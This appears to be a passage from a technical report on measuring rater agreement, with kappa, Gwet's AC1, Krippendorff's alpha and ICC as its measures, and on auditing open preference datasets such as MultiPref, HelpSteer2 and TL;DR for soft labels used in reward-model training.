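Some projects also ask raters to label single responses, for example as harmless or harmful, and most responses may be harmless. Shankar and Bangdiwala analyse a table that fits this case. Two raters agree on "harmless" 90 times out of 100, and each of them alone says "harmful" 5 times. Raw agreement is 0.90. Each rater says "harmless" 95% of the time, so the expected agreement is

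$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$$

and kappa is $(0.90-0.905)/(1-0.905)\approx-0.05$. Raters who agree on nine responses in ten appear to do slightly worse than chance.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox tends to appear once one of two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases, if the raters are equally good at recognising both. The statistician Kilem Gwet attributes it to how kappa estimates agreement by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports his objection that the estimate uses every rating, although only some ratings result from chance.

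Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps kappa's formula but calculates chance agreement differently. For two categories it is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the proportion of all ratings in one of the categories. This value is never above 0.5, and it shrinks as one label becomes dominant. In the example it is $2\times0.95\times0.05=0.095$, which gives

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.90-0.095}{1-0.095} \approx 0.89$$

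AC1 is closer to the raw agreement, but it can obscure whether raters agree on which responses are harmful, which a safety team wants to know. In the example, the raters never agreed that a response was harmful. Shankar and Bangdiwala also include a table in which two raters agree on "harmless" 85 times and on "harmful" 5 times, and again each says "harmful" alone 5 times. Raw agreement is still 0.90. Although the raters now agree on some of the harmful responses, AC1 falls from 0.89 to 0.88, while kappa rises from −0.05 to 0.44.

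A better solution, which Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed in 1990, is to calculate agreement separately for each label. For "harmful", agreement is twice the number of responses that both raters labelled "harmful", divided by the total number of "harmful" labels from both raters. This is 0/10 = 0 in the original table and 10/20 = 0.5 in the other. For "harmless", agreement is about 0.95 in both tables.

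Researchers disagree on whether AC1 can be interpreted with the verbal scale that Landis and Koch published for kappa in 1977. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applies the scale to both coefficients. For one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder, kappa was 0.565 ("moderate") and AC1 was 0.757 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* rejects using the scale for AC1 because the two coefficients are not comparable. That seems right, since switching formulas would move the same ratings up a grade.

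This is a problem for safety labels, rarely used ties, and comparisons in which one model's response always comes first. It doesn't affect randomly ordered comparisons, where both options are about equally common.

### More than two raters and missing votes

Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who judge the same items. Preference datasets often have more than two raters, and the raters usually change from one comparison to the next.

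Fleiss' kappa handles any fixed number of raters. For each item, the researcher calculates the share of pairs of raters who agree, which is 3 out of 6 for a 3–1 vote. The average over all items is the observed agreement, and the researcher calculates the expected agreement from the pooled votes. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) points out that Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, despite its name.

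The formula needs the same number of votes on every item. It uses only the number of votes in each category, so different people can in principle rate different items. *Sparse Probability of Agreement*, however, considers the coefficient unsuitable when each rater sees only part of the data. It notes that researchers then either discard items or treat several people as one rater, and that papers don't always make clear which.

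Krippendorff's alpha allows for both problems. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For votes between two responses, the observed disagreement $D_o$ is the share of differing pairs on each comparison, averaged over comparisons, with each comparison weighted by its number of votes. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the share of pairs that would differ if all the votes in the dataset belonged to a single comparison. In the table for raters A and B, 25 of 100 pairs differ. The pool contains 115 votes for the first response and 85 for the second, so

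$$D_e = \frac{2\times115\times85}{200\times199} \approx 0.49$$

and alpha is again about 0.49.

Krippendorff's alpha can differ from Cohen's kappa even for two raters with complete data, because alpha's formula pools the raters' choices. In the table where one rater chose the first category 60% of the time and the other 30%, alpha is 0.20 and kappa is 0.26. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, nevertheless describes the two as equivalent whenever there are two raters and complete data.

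Krippendorff's alpha leaves out any item with only one rating, because a single rating can't form a pair. In Krippendorff's example of missing data, four observers gave 41 ratings to 12 items. One item received only one rating, so alpha is calculated from the other 40. A developer with 100,000 comparisons, of which 2,000 have a second vote, can therefore calculate alpha, but only for those 2,000. The result can be extended to the other 98,000 only if the developer chose the 2,000 at random.

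The main coefficients differ in what they allow:

| Coefficient | Kind of judgement | Number of raters may vary | Raters may change between items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Categories | No, always two | No |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | No, always two | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories | No | Yes, with the reservation above |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or scores | Yes | Yes |
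| Gwet's AC1 | Categories | Yes | Yes |
| Intraclass correlation | Scores | In some versions | In some versions |

Even with a suitable coefficient, the researcher has to decide which blanks count as missing votes. For *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three people label the emotions in 1,677 sentences of a Hemingway novel. One labelled only 184 sentences and left most of the others blank, although "no emotion" was an available answer. When the researchers counted her blanks as "no", her agreement with the other two was about 0.08 on the F1 score, which measures overlap between two sets of labels. When they used only the 184 sentences, it rose to between 0.38 and 0.39. Part of the rise probably came from the choice of sentences, because agreement between the other two raters also rose on this subset, from 0.38 to 0.49.

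### Strong preferences and scores

Many projects record how strongly a rater prefers a response. Weighted kappa takes this into account by making large differences count more than small ones. With quadratic weights, the size of a disagreement is the squared distance between the two answers, and

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\text{average squared distance observed}}{\text{average squared distance expected by chance}}$$

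Suppose that raters score a strong preference for the first response as 2 and a slight one as 1, and use −2 and −1 for the second response. If two raters slightly prefer opposite responses, their scores differ by 2, and the squared difference is 4. If both preferences are strong, the scores differ by 4, and the squared difference is 16.

Weighting can change kappa substantially. If two raters agree on the winner in 75% of randomly ordered comparisons, ordinary kappa is 0.50. Weighted kappa can be 0.85 if their preferences are strong when they agree and slight when they disagree, or −0.14 if the reverse is true. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports quadratic-weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so these values can't be compared with an ordinary kappa calculated from winners.

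Alpha can also account for how far apart ratings are. Krippendorff's 41 ratings give an alpha of 0.74 when treated as category names, 0.82 as ranks, and 0.85 as points on an evenly spaced scale.

For scores, researchers can also use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the proportion of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters and error}}}$$

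James lists six common versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which can give very different results. Some describe the reliability of one rater's score, and others describe the reliability of several raters' average score. If differences between items account for 40% of the variance in scores, a single score has an ICC of 0.40, but an average of four has an ICC of 0.73. The higher figure means that another four raters would produce a similar average, not that the raters agree with one another.

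The versions also differ in whether they penalise a rater for giving consistently generous scores. For soft labels, this generosity is harmless as long as the same rater scores both responses.

Raters can give similar scores and still disagree about which response is better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) had two people rate each response in a Korean dataset from 1 to 5, and 83.85% of the pairs of scores were identical or one point apart. Two people choosing scores at random would match this closely 52% of the time. If one rater gives two responses 4 and 3 while the other gives them 3 and 4, their scores differ by only one point on each response, but they prefer different responses. Son and colleagues averaged the scores that were at most one point apart and excluded the rest, along with responses that had only one score. This is reasonable for a test set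 that needs clear answers, but it removes the largest disagreements from the data.

### Ties and slight preferences

A rater who calls a tie neither supports the majority nor opposes it, so the developer has to decide how to count her. Suppose two raters judge 100 randomly ordered comparisons. They choose the same winner in 60 and opposite winners in 10. In the other 30, one of them picks a winner and the other calls a tie, with each rater calling 15 ties. The same votes produce three different results:

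| Treatment of ties | Agreement credited | Expected by chance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate third category | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Halfway between the two responses, with quadratic weights | 0.825 | 0.575 | 0.59 |
| Dropped | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Counting ties as a separate category treats "tie" against "first" as being as serious a disagreement as "second" against "first". Quadratic weights give three quarters of the credit for a full match when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a response. Dropping ties discards the most evidence, leaving only 70 comparisons with two votes. It also gives the highest coefficient, because the remaining comparisons are likely to be the easier ones, as raters tend to call ties when the responses are close.

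Dropping ties also creates comparisons with a single vote. In the example, 30 of the 100 comparisons keep only one of their two votes, so their soft labels become 0 or 1. This can happen even with four raters. If one prefers the first response and three call it a tie, dropping the ties gives a soft label of 1, while counting each tie as half a vote gives 0.625. A developer who drops ties, as Halpern and colleagues do with MultiPref, should therefore count the remaining votes before deciding that a comparison has enough raters. Dropping ties also changes the label's meaning, since it now estimates the share who prefer the first response among people who have a preference.

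Whether MultiPref or HelpSteer2 has more disagreement depends on the rule for counting slight preferences. MultiPref's raters could mark a response as slightly or significantly better, or call a tie. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They counted a comparison as diverging if raters disagreed on the winner, unless all the votes were ties or slight preferences. By this rule, about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 diverge. When they required a significant preference for each response, the figures fell to 11% and 15%, reversing the order of the two datasets.

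### What a low coefficient shows

A low coefficient shows that raters agree little more often than the chance model predicts, but it doesn't show why. James lists ambiguous items, unclear guidelines and differing preferences among the possible causes. Careless raters can also lower the coefficient.

Kappa is also a poor guide to whether soft labels are accurate. Suppose 60% of people favour one response in every comparison. Kappa is then only 0.04, but with 100 raters per comparison the soft label would typically be within about five percentage points of the population share. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* repeats the standard view that reliable annotation is necessary but not sufficient for high-quality labels. That view holds when each item has one correct label. If the aim is to measure how opinion is split, agreement between individual raters matters less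 than whether another panel of the same size would produce a similar share.

Fixed thresholds are therefore hard to justify for preferences. Artstein and Poesio mention an agreement coefficient of 0.67 as an accepted minimum in their field. If the responses were shown in random order and the same share of people favoured the more popular one in every comparison, that share would have to be about 91% to reach 0.67. A dataset about matters of taste could fall far short of this even if every rater were careful.

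A high coefficient can also be misleading. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong, and James adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. If a developer told raters always to prefer the longer response, they would agree almost perfectly, but the developer would learn nothing from their votes about what they like.

Agreement coefficients are also subject to sampling error, and James recommends publishing a confidence interval with each one. For the 100 comparisons judged by raters A and B, the approximate 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.32 to 0.66. A kappa of 0.40 on a second dataset of the same size wouldn't be good evidence that its raters agree less than A and B.

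Even a precise coefficient doesn't show which comparisons are contested, because it is calculated from an average over the dataset. Raters A and B disagreed on 25 of their 100 comparisons. Suppose they disagreed on 3 of the 60 factual questions and 22 of the 40 requests for personal advice. If chance agreement is one half, the coefficient is 0.90 for the factual questions, −0.10 for the advice and 0.50 for the whole set. It would also be 0.50 for the whole set if they had disagreed at the same rate on both topics.

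Calculating a coefficient for each topic helps only if the developer has chosen the right topics, and it still doesn't describe individual comparisons. The two datasets in the previous section with an average disagreement rate of 0.375 would both have a kappa of 0.25, although in one every comparison is moderately contested and in the other a quarter are unanimous. James recommends reporting measures of how labels are spread alongside the coefficient. For soft labels, the developer also needs the individual votes on each comparison, or at least the number for each option, because these can't be recovered from a published summary.

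## Which open datasets meet the requirement, and why do many fail it?

Few open preference datasets contain enough votes to calculate a soft label for every comparison. MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 do, because several raters judged each pair of responses. So does PersonalLLM, although its "raters" are ten reward models. A small part of Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries, also qualifies.

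Halpern and colleagues required the datasets for their experiments to have more than one rater per comparison. The datasets also had to compare two different language-model outputs, or at least include data from which a developer could reconstruct such comparisons. They report that many open datasets meet only one of these conditions. Some projects pay for only one vote per comparison. Others collect several votes but publish only a summary, remove the contested comparisons, or give every rater different responses to judge.

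### One vote per comparison

TL;DR is the clearest case of deliberately collecting single votes. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired people through a freelancing platform and two labelling companies to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. They usually collected one vote per comparison "in order to maximize label throughput". With three votes per comparison, the same money would have covered a third as many comparisons.

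They also measured what a second and third vote would have added. Two labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data. On comparisons with enough shared votes, a single labeller matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three labellers matched it 77%.

A rough calculation reproduces this gain. It assumes that the same share of people prefers the more popular summary in every comparison. For two random raters to agree 72% of the time, that share must be about 83%. The majority of three raters would then pick the more popular summary 92% of the time, and would agree with one further person from the same population 78% of the time. Even with an unlimited number of raters, the majority would agree with that person only 83% of the time. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so the model is too simple, but its prediction of 78% is close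 to the observed 77%. The researchers therefore seem to have behaved much like extra raters. On one subset of comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

Single votes were defensible for this project. Its stated aim was to produce the best possible summaries in the researchers' own judgement, and a gain of five percentage points may not be worth tripling the cost.

Some comparisons did receive several votes. Each labeller got about 10–20% of her questions from a shared pool, which the researchers used to check how well labellers agreed. A shared pool concentrates many votes on few comparisons. If 15 of every 100 votes go to shared questions, and each shared question gets 7.5 votes, the 100 votes cover 85 comparisons once and only 2 repeatedly. With two votes per shared question, the same 15 votes would cover seven or eight comparisons.

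Halpern and colleagues kept only the TL;DR comparisons with at least two votes. This left 3,217 comparisons with an average of 7.56 votes each, or about 24,300 votes. Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 comparisons in their main dataset, and a fifth of that is only about 13,000, so part of the subset probably comes from the evaluation data they released alongside it.

Results from this subset may not apply to the rest of TL;DR. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The subset would understate disagreement in the whole dataset if the shared questions were easier than average, and overstate it if they were harder.

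The votes may also not be fully independent. Labellers could discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room, and the researchers showed them cases where they had disagreed. Discussion can change votes a great deal. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the comparison, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. The project also kept only labellers who agreed with the researchers often enough, and dismissed the lowest performers. A soft label from TL;DR therefore estimates the split among people whom the researchers had trained and selected for agreement, and Reddit readers may well be more divided.

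### Several votes collected, only a summary released

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had several raters per comparison from the start, but according to Zhang and colleagues, both datasets originally contained only annotations aggregated across raters. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes with the help of the datasets' creators and released them.

Even a summary more detailed than a hard label hides how raters split. On a scale from −3 to 3, where negative numbers favour the first response and positive numbers favour the second, votes of 1, 1 and 1 have the same average as votes of 2, 2 and −1. All three raters prefer the second response in the first case, but only two do in the other.

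This failure is the easiest to fix because the expensive work, collecting the ratings, is already done. If raters' privacy is a concern, the project can replace their names with random codes or publish only the number of votes for each option. Either is enough to compute a soft label.

The individual votes also show who the raters were. For MultiPref, 189 people recruited through the platform Prolific each judged about 225 comparisons, giving about 42,500 judgements, or four for each of some 10,600 comparisons. Two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each comparison, and the project distinguished the two groups partly by education.

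Such a panel samples two populations separately, with two crowdworkers and two experts. Suppose 80% of crowdworkers prefer the first response but only 40% of experts do. The soft label then estimates the midpoint, 60%, regardless of what share of the model's users are experts. The noise floor is 0.05, slightly lower than the 0.06 expected from four raters drawn at random from one population in which 60% prefer the first response. A developer who wants the opinion of crowdworkers alone has only two votes per comparison.

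Published descriptions of MultiPref also conflict. Halpern and colleagues write that the dataset collected individual judgements "rather than direct pairwise comparisons", and that they turned each judgement into a vote. Zhang and colleagues describe raters who compared the two responses directly and could call a tie. The labels in the data support the second description, since Fang and colleagues list options such as "A is clearly better" and "A is slightly better", which only make sense if the rater saw both responses. The difference matters when combining datasets because direct choices and converted scores often disagree.

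### Contested comparisons removed

Filtering is harder to notice than aggregation, because the remaining data can look complete. Zhang and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original HelpSteer2 release left out comparisons with high disagreement. That release had about 10,000 comparisons, while their version, which includes all the annotations, has about 12,000, so roughly one comparison in six was missing from the original.

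*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) describes a similar procedure in detail. Raters scored the two HelpSteer2 responses separately and also stated which they preferred. The researchers asked for three to five raters per task. Each rater chose a value from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"). The scale had no zero because the researchers wanted raters to look for small differences and commit to a choice. Raters could also mark both responses as invalid, and the researchers discarded these votes.

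They then cleaned the data in three steps. They kept the three most similar votes on each task and rounded their average to the nearest whole number. They removed the task if the three votes spanned more than two points. Finally, they removed every task whose rounded average was zero. Some examples show the effect:

| Votes | Votes kept | Rounded average | Result | Share of all raters preferring the first response |
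|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −2, −2 | all | −2 | Stays | 100% |
| −2, −2, −1, 3 | −2, −2, −1 | −2 | Stays | 75% |
| −1, −1, −1, 2, 3 | −1, −1, −1 | −1 | Stays | 60% |
| −1, −1, 1 | all | 0 | Removed | 67% |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 1 | Removed (spans 4 points) | 50% |

These rules leave no disagreement about which response won. Since raters couldn't choose zero, two votes for different responses are at least two points apart, and they stay within the span limit only if one is −1 and the other is 1. Any three votes that mix −1s and 1s average −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to zero, so the last step removes them. A soft label calculated from the three kept votes would therefore always be 0 or 1. In the third row of the table, two of five raters preferred the other response, but this couldn't be seen in the cleaned votes.

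The limit on the span removed 10% of the tasks, and 22% of the rest were dropped because their votes averaged zero. This left 7,118 tasks, a loss of about 30%. Removing outlying votes and widely spread tasks raised quadratic-weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, and removing the zeros raised it to 0.878. Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of good reliability, but the original 0.489 is the figure that describes how far the raters agreed, because selecting similar votes almost guaranteed a high coefficient.

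The cleaning may still have been sensible for Wang and colleagues, who wanted to train on tasks with a clear winner. A reward model they trained on this data led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024 with a score of 94.1. But RewardBench only tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher, so a high score doesn't show that the model can distinguish a 3–2 vote from a unanimous one.

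By contrast, filtering did not help Stiennon and colleagues, even on their own measure of accuracy. Their labellers rated their confidence on a nine-point scale. Low-confidence votes improved the reward model less than the others did, but including them still worked better than leaving them out. Removing the labellers who agreed least with the rest didn't help either. The votes were on summaries of Reddit posts, so the result may not carry over to general chat, but it is a reason to test a filter before applying it.

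Developers can also filter a dataset after its release. Fang and colleagues, for example, discard evenly split comparisons. Their MultiPref training set has about 8,000 comparisons, so well over a thousand seem to be missing, even allowing for the 5% of prompts set aside for testing. Suppose four people voted on each comparison and the population were evenly divided on all of them. Three eighths of the comparisons would be split 2–2. If the developer removes these, 80% of the rest are split 3–1 and 20% are unanimous, so the mean majority share is 0.80 even though the population is evenly divided.

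### Many raters who judge different responses

A dataset with many diverse raters still fails the requirement if no two of them rate the same response. Halpern and colleagues cite PRISM and DICES as datasets with diverse raters "who each rate a unique subset of responses". PRISM was designed to study how people from different cultures judge language models, and DICES covers the safety of conversational AI.

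Suppose a thousand people from many countries each write their own prompt and choose between two responses. The dataset then has only one vote per comparison. If the raters state their age, a researcher can find out whether older people choose the shorter response more often. But the researcher can't tell whether a second person would have made the same choice on any of the prompts. And if older people ask different questions, a difference between age groups may reflect the questions rather than their tastes.

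Information about the raters only partly makes up for this. Halpern and colleagues note that demographic and ideological traits explain only some of the variation in preferences, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. A model that predicts preferences from such traits would miss the disagreement among people who share them.

DICES may have at least two raters per response, since a dataset for studying how views on safety differ would normally have several people judge the same conversation. This is worth checking before ruling it out. If it does, a developer would still need to check whether it contains two responses to the same prompt. Without these, it could show how much people disagree about whether a response is safe, but not which of two responses they prefer.

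A dataset without rater overlap can be useful for other purposes. Halpern and colleagues used 50 prompts from PRISM to test whether their reward models ranked new responses differently. The test required prompts on controversial topics but no votes.

A single AI judge causes the same problem as a single human rater, even if it gives each response several scores. Fang and colleagues had a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek score each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including factual correctness, clarity and safety, and combined the results into one weighted score. All six scores come from one judge, so they show how a response does on different qualities, not how much judges differ. The researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick its most probable output every time, so asking again should give nearly the same answer. They use these scores only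 to sort responses into rough quality levels, not as votes, alongside soft labels from several raters. A dataset with only such scores would fail the requirement. A later section considers whether several different AI judges could meet it.

### The four datasets that passed

Halpern and colleagues found four datasets that met both conditions and contained disagreement between raters. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows the mean majority share expected if every rater tossed a coin. Independent votes from one population can produce a lower share only by chance.

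| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters per comparison | Mean majority share | Share expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 69% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (reward models) | 76% | 62% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 72–73% |
| TL;DR, comparisons with at least two votes | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% | at least 64% |

The figure for MultiPref is impossible if each comparison has four independent votes, each for one response or the other. With more than 9,000 comparisons, chance can't explain a gap of six points. The mixture of crowdworkers and experts could lower the figure only if the two groups held nearly opposite preferences on most comparisons.

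The treatment of ties is a more likely explanation. Halpern and colleagues state that they exclude ties, but they list the possible vote shares as 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If they had dropped each tie from its comparison, three votes would often remain and some shares would be thirds. The listed values match the winner's votes divided by four, with ties included in the four. For example, one vote for the winner and three ties would give 0.25. Counting ties this way would also explain the average of exactly 4.0 raters and the low majority share, though it contradicts their statement that the majority share is always at least one half.

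If that is what happened, some of the labels are misleading. Two votes for the first response and two ties would produce a label of 0.5, the same as two votes for each response, although nobody preferred the second. Anyone using MultiPref should recalculate the shares from the individual votes.

HelpSteer2's figure is also suspiciously low. A majority share of 74% would mean that its raters agreed about the winner hardly more often than they would by chance, which is hard to reconcile with the weighted kappa of 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues found for the same dataset. Ties may again be responsible. Halpern and colleagues derived the votes from five-point helpfulness ratings, which often give two responses the same score, and they don't say how they counted these cases. The table therefore doesn't establish that opinion is most divided on MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

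The number of comparisons given for HelpSteer2 also appears to be wrong. Halpern and colleagues report 21,000 comparisons for about 11,000 prompts, but each prompt has only two responses and so allows only one comparison. 21,000 is probably the number of responses, which would make about 10,500 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report that about 1,000 raters judged an average of 75 examples each, or about 75,000 ratings in total. This is close to the 73,500 ratings needed for 21,000 responses with 3.5 raters each.

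HelpSteer2 has two kinds of vote, because the raters scored each response and also compared the two. Halpern and colleagues used the helpfulness scores, while Fang and colleagues used the later preference data. The direct preferences seem more informative. Wang and colleagues found that when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In early experiments, they also got comparatively weak results from Bradley–Terry models trained on preferences derived from the scores. Agreement was higher for the raw preferences (weighted kappa of 0.489) than for differences between scores (0.389), though the two calculations used different scales and possibly different sets of tasks.

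PersonalLLM is by far the largest of the four datasets, partly because of how researchers build its comparisons. Each prompt has eight responses, which make 28 possible pairs, so the 9,402 training prompts yield 263,256 pairs. Ten reward models score every response, and each model's vote on a pair goes to the response it scores higher. Each prompt therefore has 80 scores but 280 votes. Many of these votes are redundant, because a model that scores response A above B and B above C must also score A above C. The dataset is useful for testing a method on many comparisons with ten votes each, but all the votes come from reward models rather than people.

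The TL;DR subset has the most human votes per comparison and the highest agreement. Its majority share is 84%, close to the 83% calculated from labellers' 72% agreement. However, the subset covers only about 1,570 prompts, all of which ask for a summary. Halpern and colleagues give GPT-3 as the source of the responses, but many of the original comparisons also included a summary written by the Reddit poster. Such comparisons account for about 44% of the labels in Stiennon and colleagues' data for their final reward models. A developer who wants only comparisons between two model outputs has to remove them.

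The choice of datasets had grown slightly by 2026. Fang and colleagues used MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM again but replaced TL;DR with HelpSteer3, a newer dataset from Nvidia. They derive its soft labels as they do for HelpSteer2, counting negative scores as votes for the first response, positive scores as votes for the second and zeros as ties. The resulting training set has about 20,000 comparisons, more than twice as many as either HelpSteer2 or MultiPref provides after the same processing.

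The following table summarises what each source offers to someone who wants soft labels:

| Source | Raters per comparison | Individual votes available | Filtering and other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, most comparisons | 1 person | Yes | No overlap, so only hard labels |
| TL;DR, shared comparisons | 2 or more people | Yes | Trained raters who could confer; summaries only |
| MultiPref | 4 people | Yes, but not at first | Half crowdworkers, half experts; ties need care |
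| HelpSteer2, original release | 3–5 people | No | Contested comparisons removed |
| HelpSteer2, individual annotations | 3–5 people | Yes | Votes must be derived from scores |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, cleaned labels | 3–5 people, at most 3 votes used | No, only a rounded average | All disagreement about the winner removed |
| HelpSteer3 | Several | Yes | Fang and colleagues drop even splits |
| PersonalLLM | 10 reward models | Yes | No human votes |
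| PRISM | 1 person, by Halpern and colleagues' description | Yes | Raters judge different responses |

Halpern and colleagues treat rater identities as unavailable in their experiments, and their method doesn't need them. But a code for each rater lets developers check that the votes on a comparison come from different people. It also lets them match one person's scores for two responses.

### How to audit a dataset

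A developer can find most of these problems in an afternoon, before training anything.

1. **Find out what a row contains.** It may be a comparison, a single vote or a single response. The count of 21,000 for HelpSteer2 went wrong at this step. TL;DR's 64,832 "comparisons" also look like votes, since the labels behind the final reward models add up to 64,709.

2. **Group the votes by comparison.** Votes belong together if they concern the same prompt and the same two responses. Some raters may have seen the responses in the opposite order, so the developer has to reverse their votes first. If raters scored responses separately, only those who scored both count.

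3. **Count the raters who remain.** The developer should choose a rule for ties, remove skipped and invalid judgements, and then count how many comparisons have one, two, three or more different raters. An average is not enough. A dataset with an average of two raters may have two on every comparison, or three on half of them and one on the other half.

4. **Check that the numbers are votes.** A value that raters couldn't choose must come from averaging. In HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, a zero can't be anybody's vote. If the dataset gives only shares, multiplying each share by the number of raters should produce a whole number, or a half where ties count as half a vote.

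5. **Look for ways in which raters influenced each other.** The documentation may mention group discussions, reviewers who saw earlier answers, or repeated runs of one AI model. Such votes aren't independent.

6. **Look for missing disagreement.** The number of comparisons that a project collected may be higher than the number that it released. If every comparison has four votes and none of them is split 2–2, somebody has almost certainly removed the even splits. A mean majority share below the level expected from coin tosses points to an error in how the votes were counted.

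7. **Compare the overlap with the rest of the data.** If only some comparisons have several votes, the developer should check whether they resemble the others in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses, and the length of the responses. Where they don't, an estimate of disagreement applies only to the comparisons with several votes.

If a dataset fails because its makers published only majority labels or averages, it is worth asking them for the original votes before paying for new ones. Zhang and colleagues obtained two datasets this way.

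## Do split votes show different preferences or mistakes?

The single vote for the gentle response in the business-plan example has two possible explanations. The noise reading is that one response is better, each vote is an imperfect attempt to identify it, and the dissenting rater got it wrong. The preference reading is that people want different things from a response, and she chose the one that suits her.

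In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) adapt methods from survey research and psychological testing into one statistical framework that covers both mistakes and different preferences. In the noise version, every item has one true label, and raters miss it because the item is hard, because they have lasting weaknesses such as a lack of expertise, or because they are momentarily tired or distracted. In the preference version, each rater also has her own true label, which she can still fail to report. A dataset can therefore contain both different preferences and mistakes, and Chew and colleagues expect most real tasks to involve both.

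Votes of 3–1 and 6–2 both give a soft label of 0.75, but what that label means depends on whether the raters made mistakes or have different preferences. Suppose the splits are mistakes, each rater picks the better response 75% of the time, and neither response has an advantage before the vote. The probability that the first response is better is then 0.9 after a 3–1 vote and 0.99 after a 6–2 vote. A developer who wants to train on the right answer should therefore move the label towards 1 as votes accumulate in this ratio. If the splits reflect different preferences, both votes give the same estimate, that 75% of people prefer the first response, and the 6–2 vote only reduces the margin of error.

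The remedy also depends on whether raters made mistakes or have different preferences. Clearer instructions and more careful raters would reduce mistakes, but they wouldn't make people who like short answers prefer long ones. If a project dismissed those raters, its data would leave out part of the population.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in the comparisons they counted as diverging, which made up about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. These shares don't favour either explanation, because four raters with the same preferences would also split on 40% of comparisons if each picked the worse response by mistake 12% of the time.

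The causes of disagreement are more informative. The researchers drew up a list of ten from 100 diverging comparisons in each dataset, and three of the researchers then labelled 50 new diverging comparisons from each. A comparison could have several causes.

| Cause | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which interpretation of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
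| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | The style of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusals because the model claims it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
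| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Responses with false or broken content | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than rater errors. In one such comparison, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. The researchers also find that ordinary reward models fail to identify these comparisons as contested.

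Split votes on underspecified tasks don't fit either explanation well. One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the database in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The raters had to guess what the user wanted, so they may have disagreed without having lasting differences in taste or making a mistake. One more sentence in the prompt could have made the user's intent clear.

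The frequencies are rough. Each column adds up to just over 160%, so comparisons had more than one cause on average, and length may not have decided the vote in all of the 38% marked for verbosity. If the figures come from 50 comparisons per dataset, the 95% interval for errors runs from about 7% to 26% in MultiPref and from 14% to 37% in HelpSteer2. At least one figure must have another basis, because 5% of 50 is two and a half comparisons. The three researchers also agreed only moderately. Kappa for the exact set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

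A larger problem is that the causes assigned to split votes are the researchers' interpretations. The error category covers faults in the responses, which raters may have overlooked or judged differently, but it doesn't cover raters who skimmed. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so if a rater misread one, a researcher could easily attribute the split to verbosity later. Because the sample contained only comparisons where raters diverged, it can't show whether length differences are more common when raters disagree than when they agree. The taxonomy makes it plausible that most split votes reflect different preferences, but it doesn't establish that the raters would have stood by their choices.

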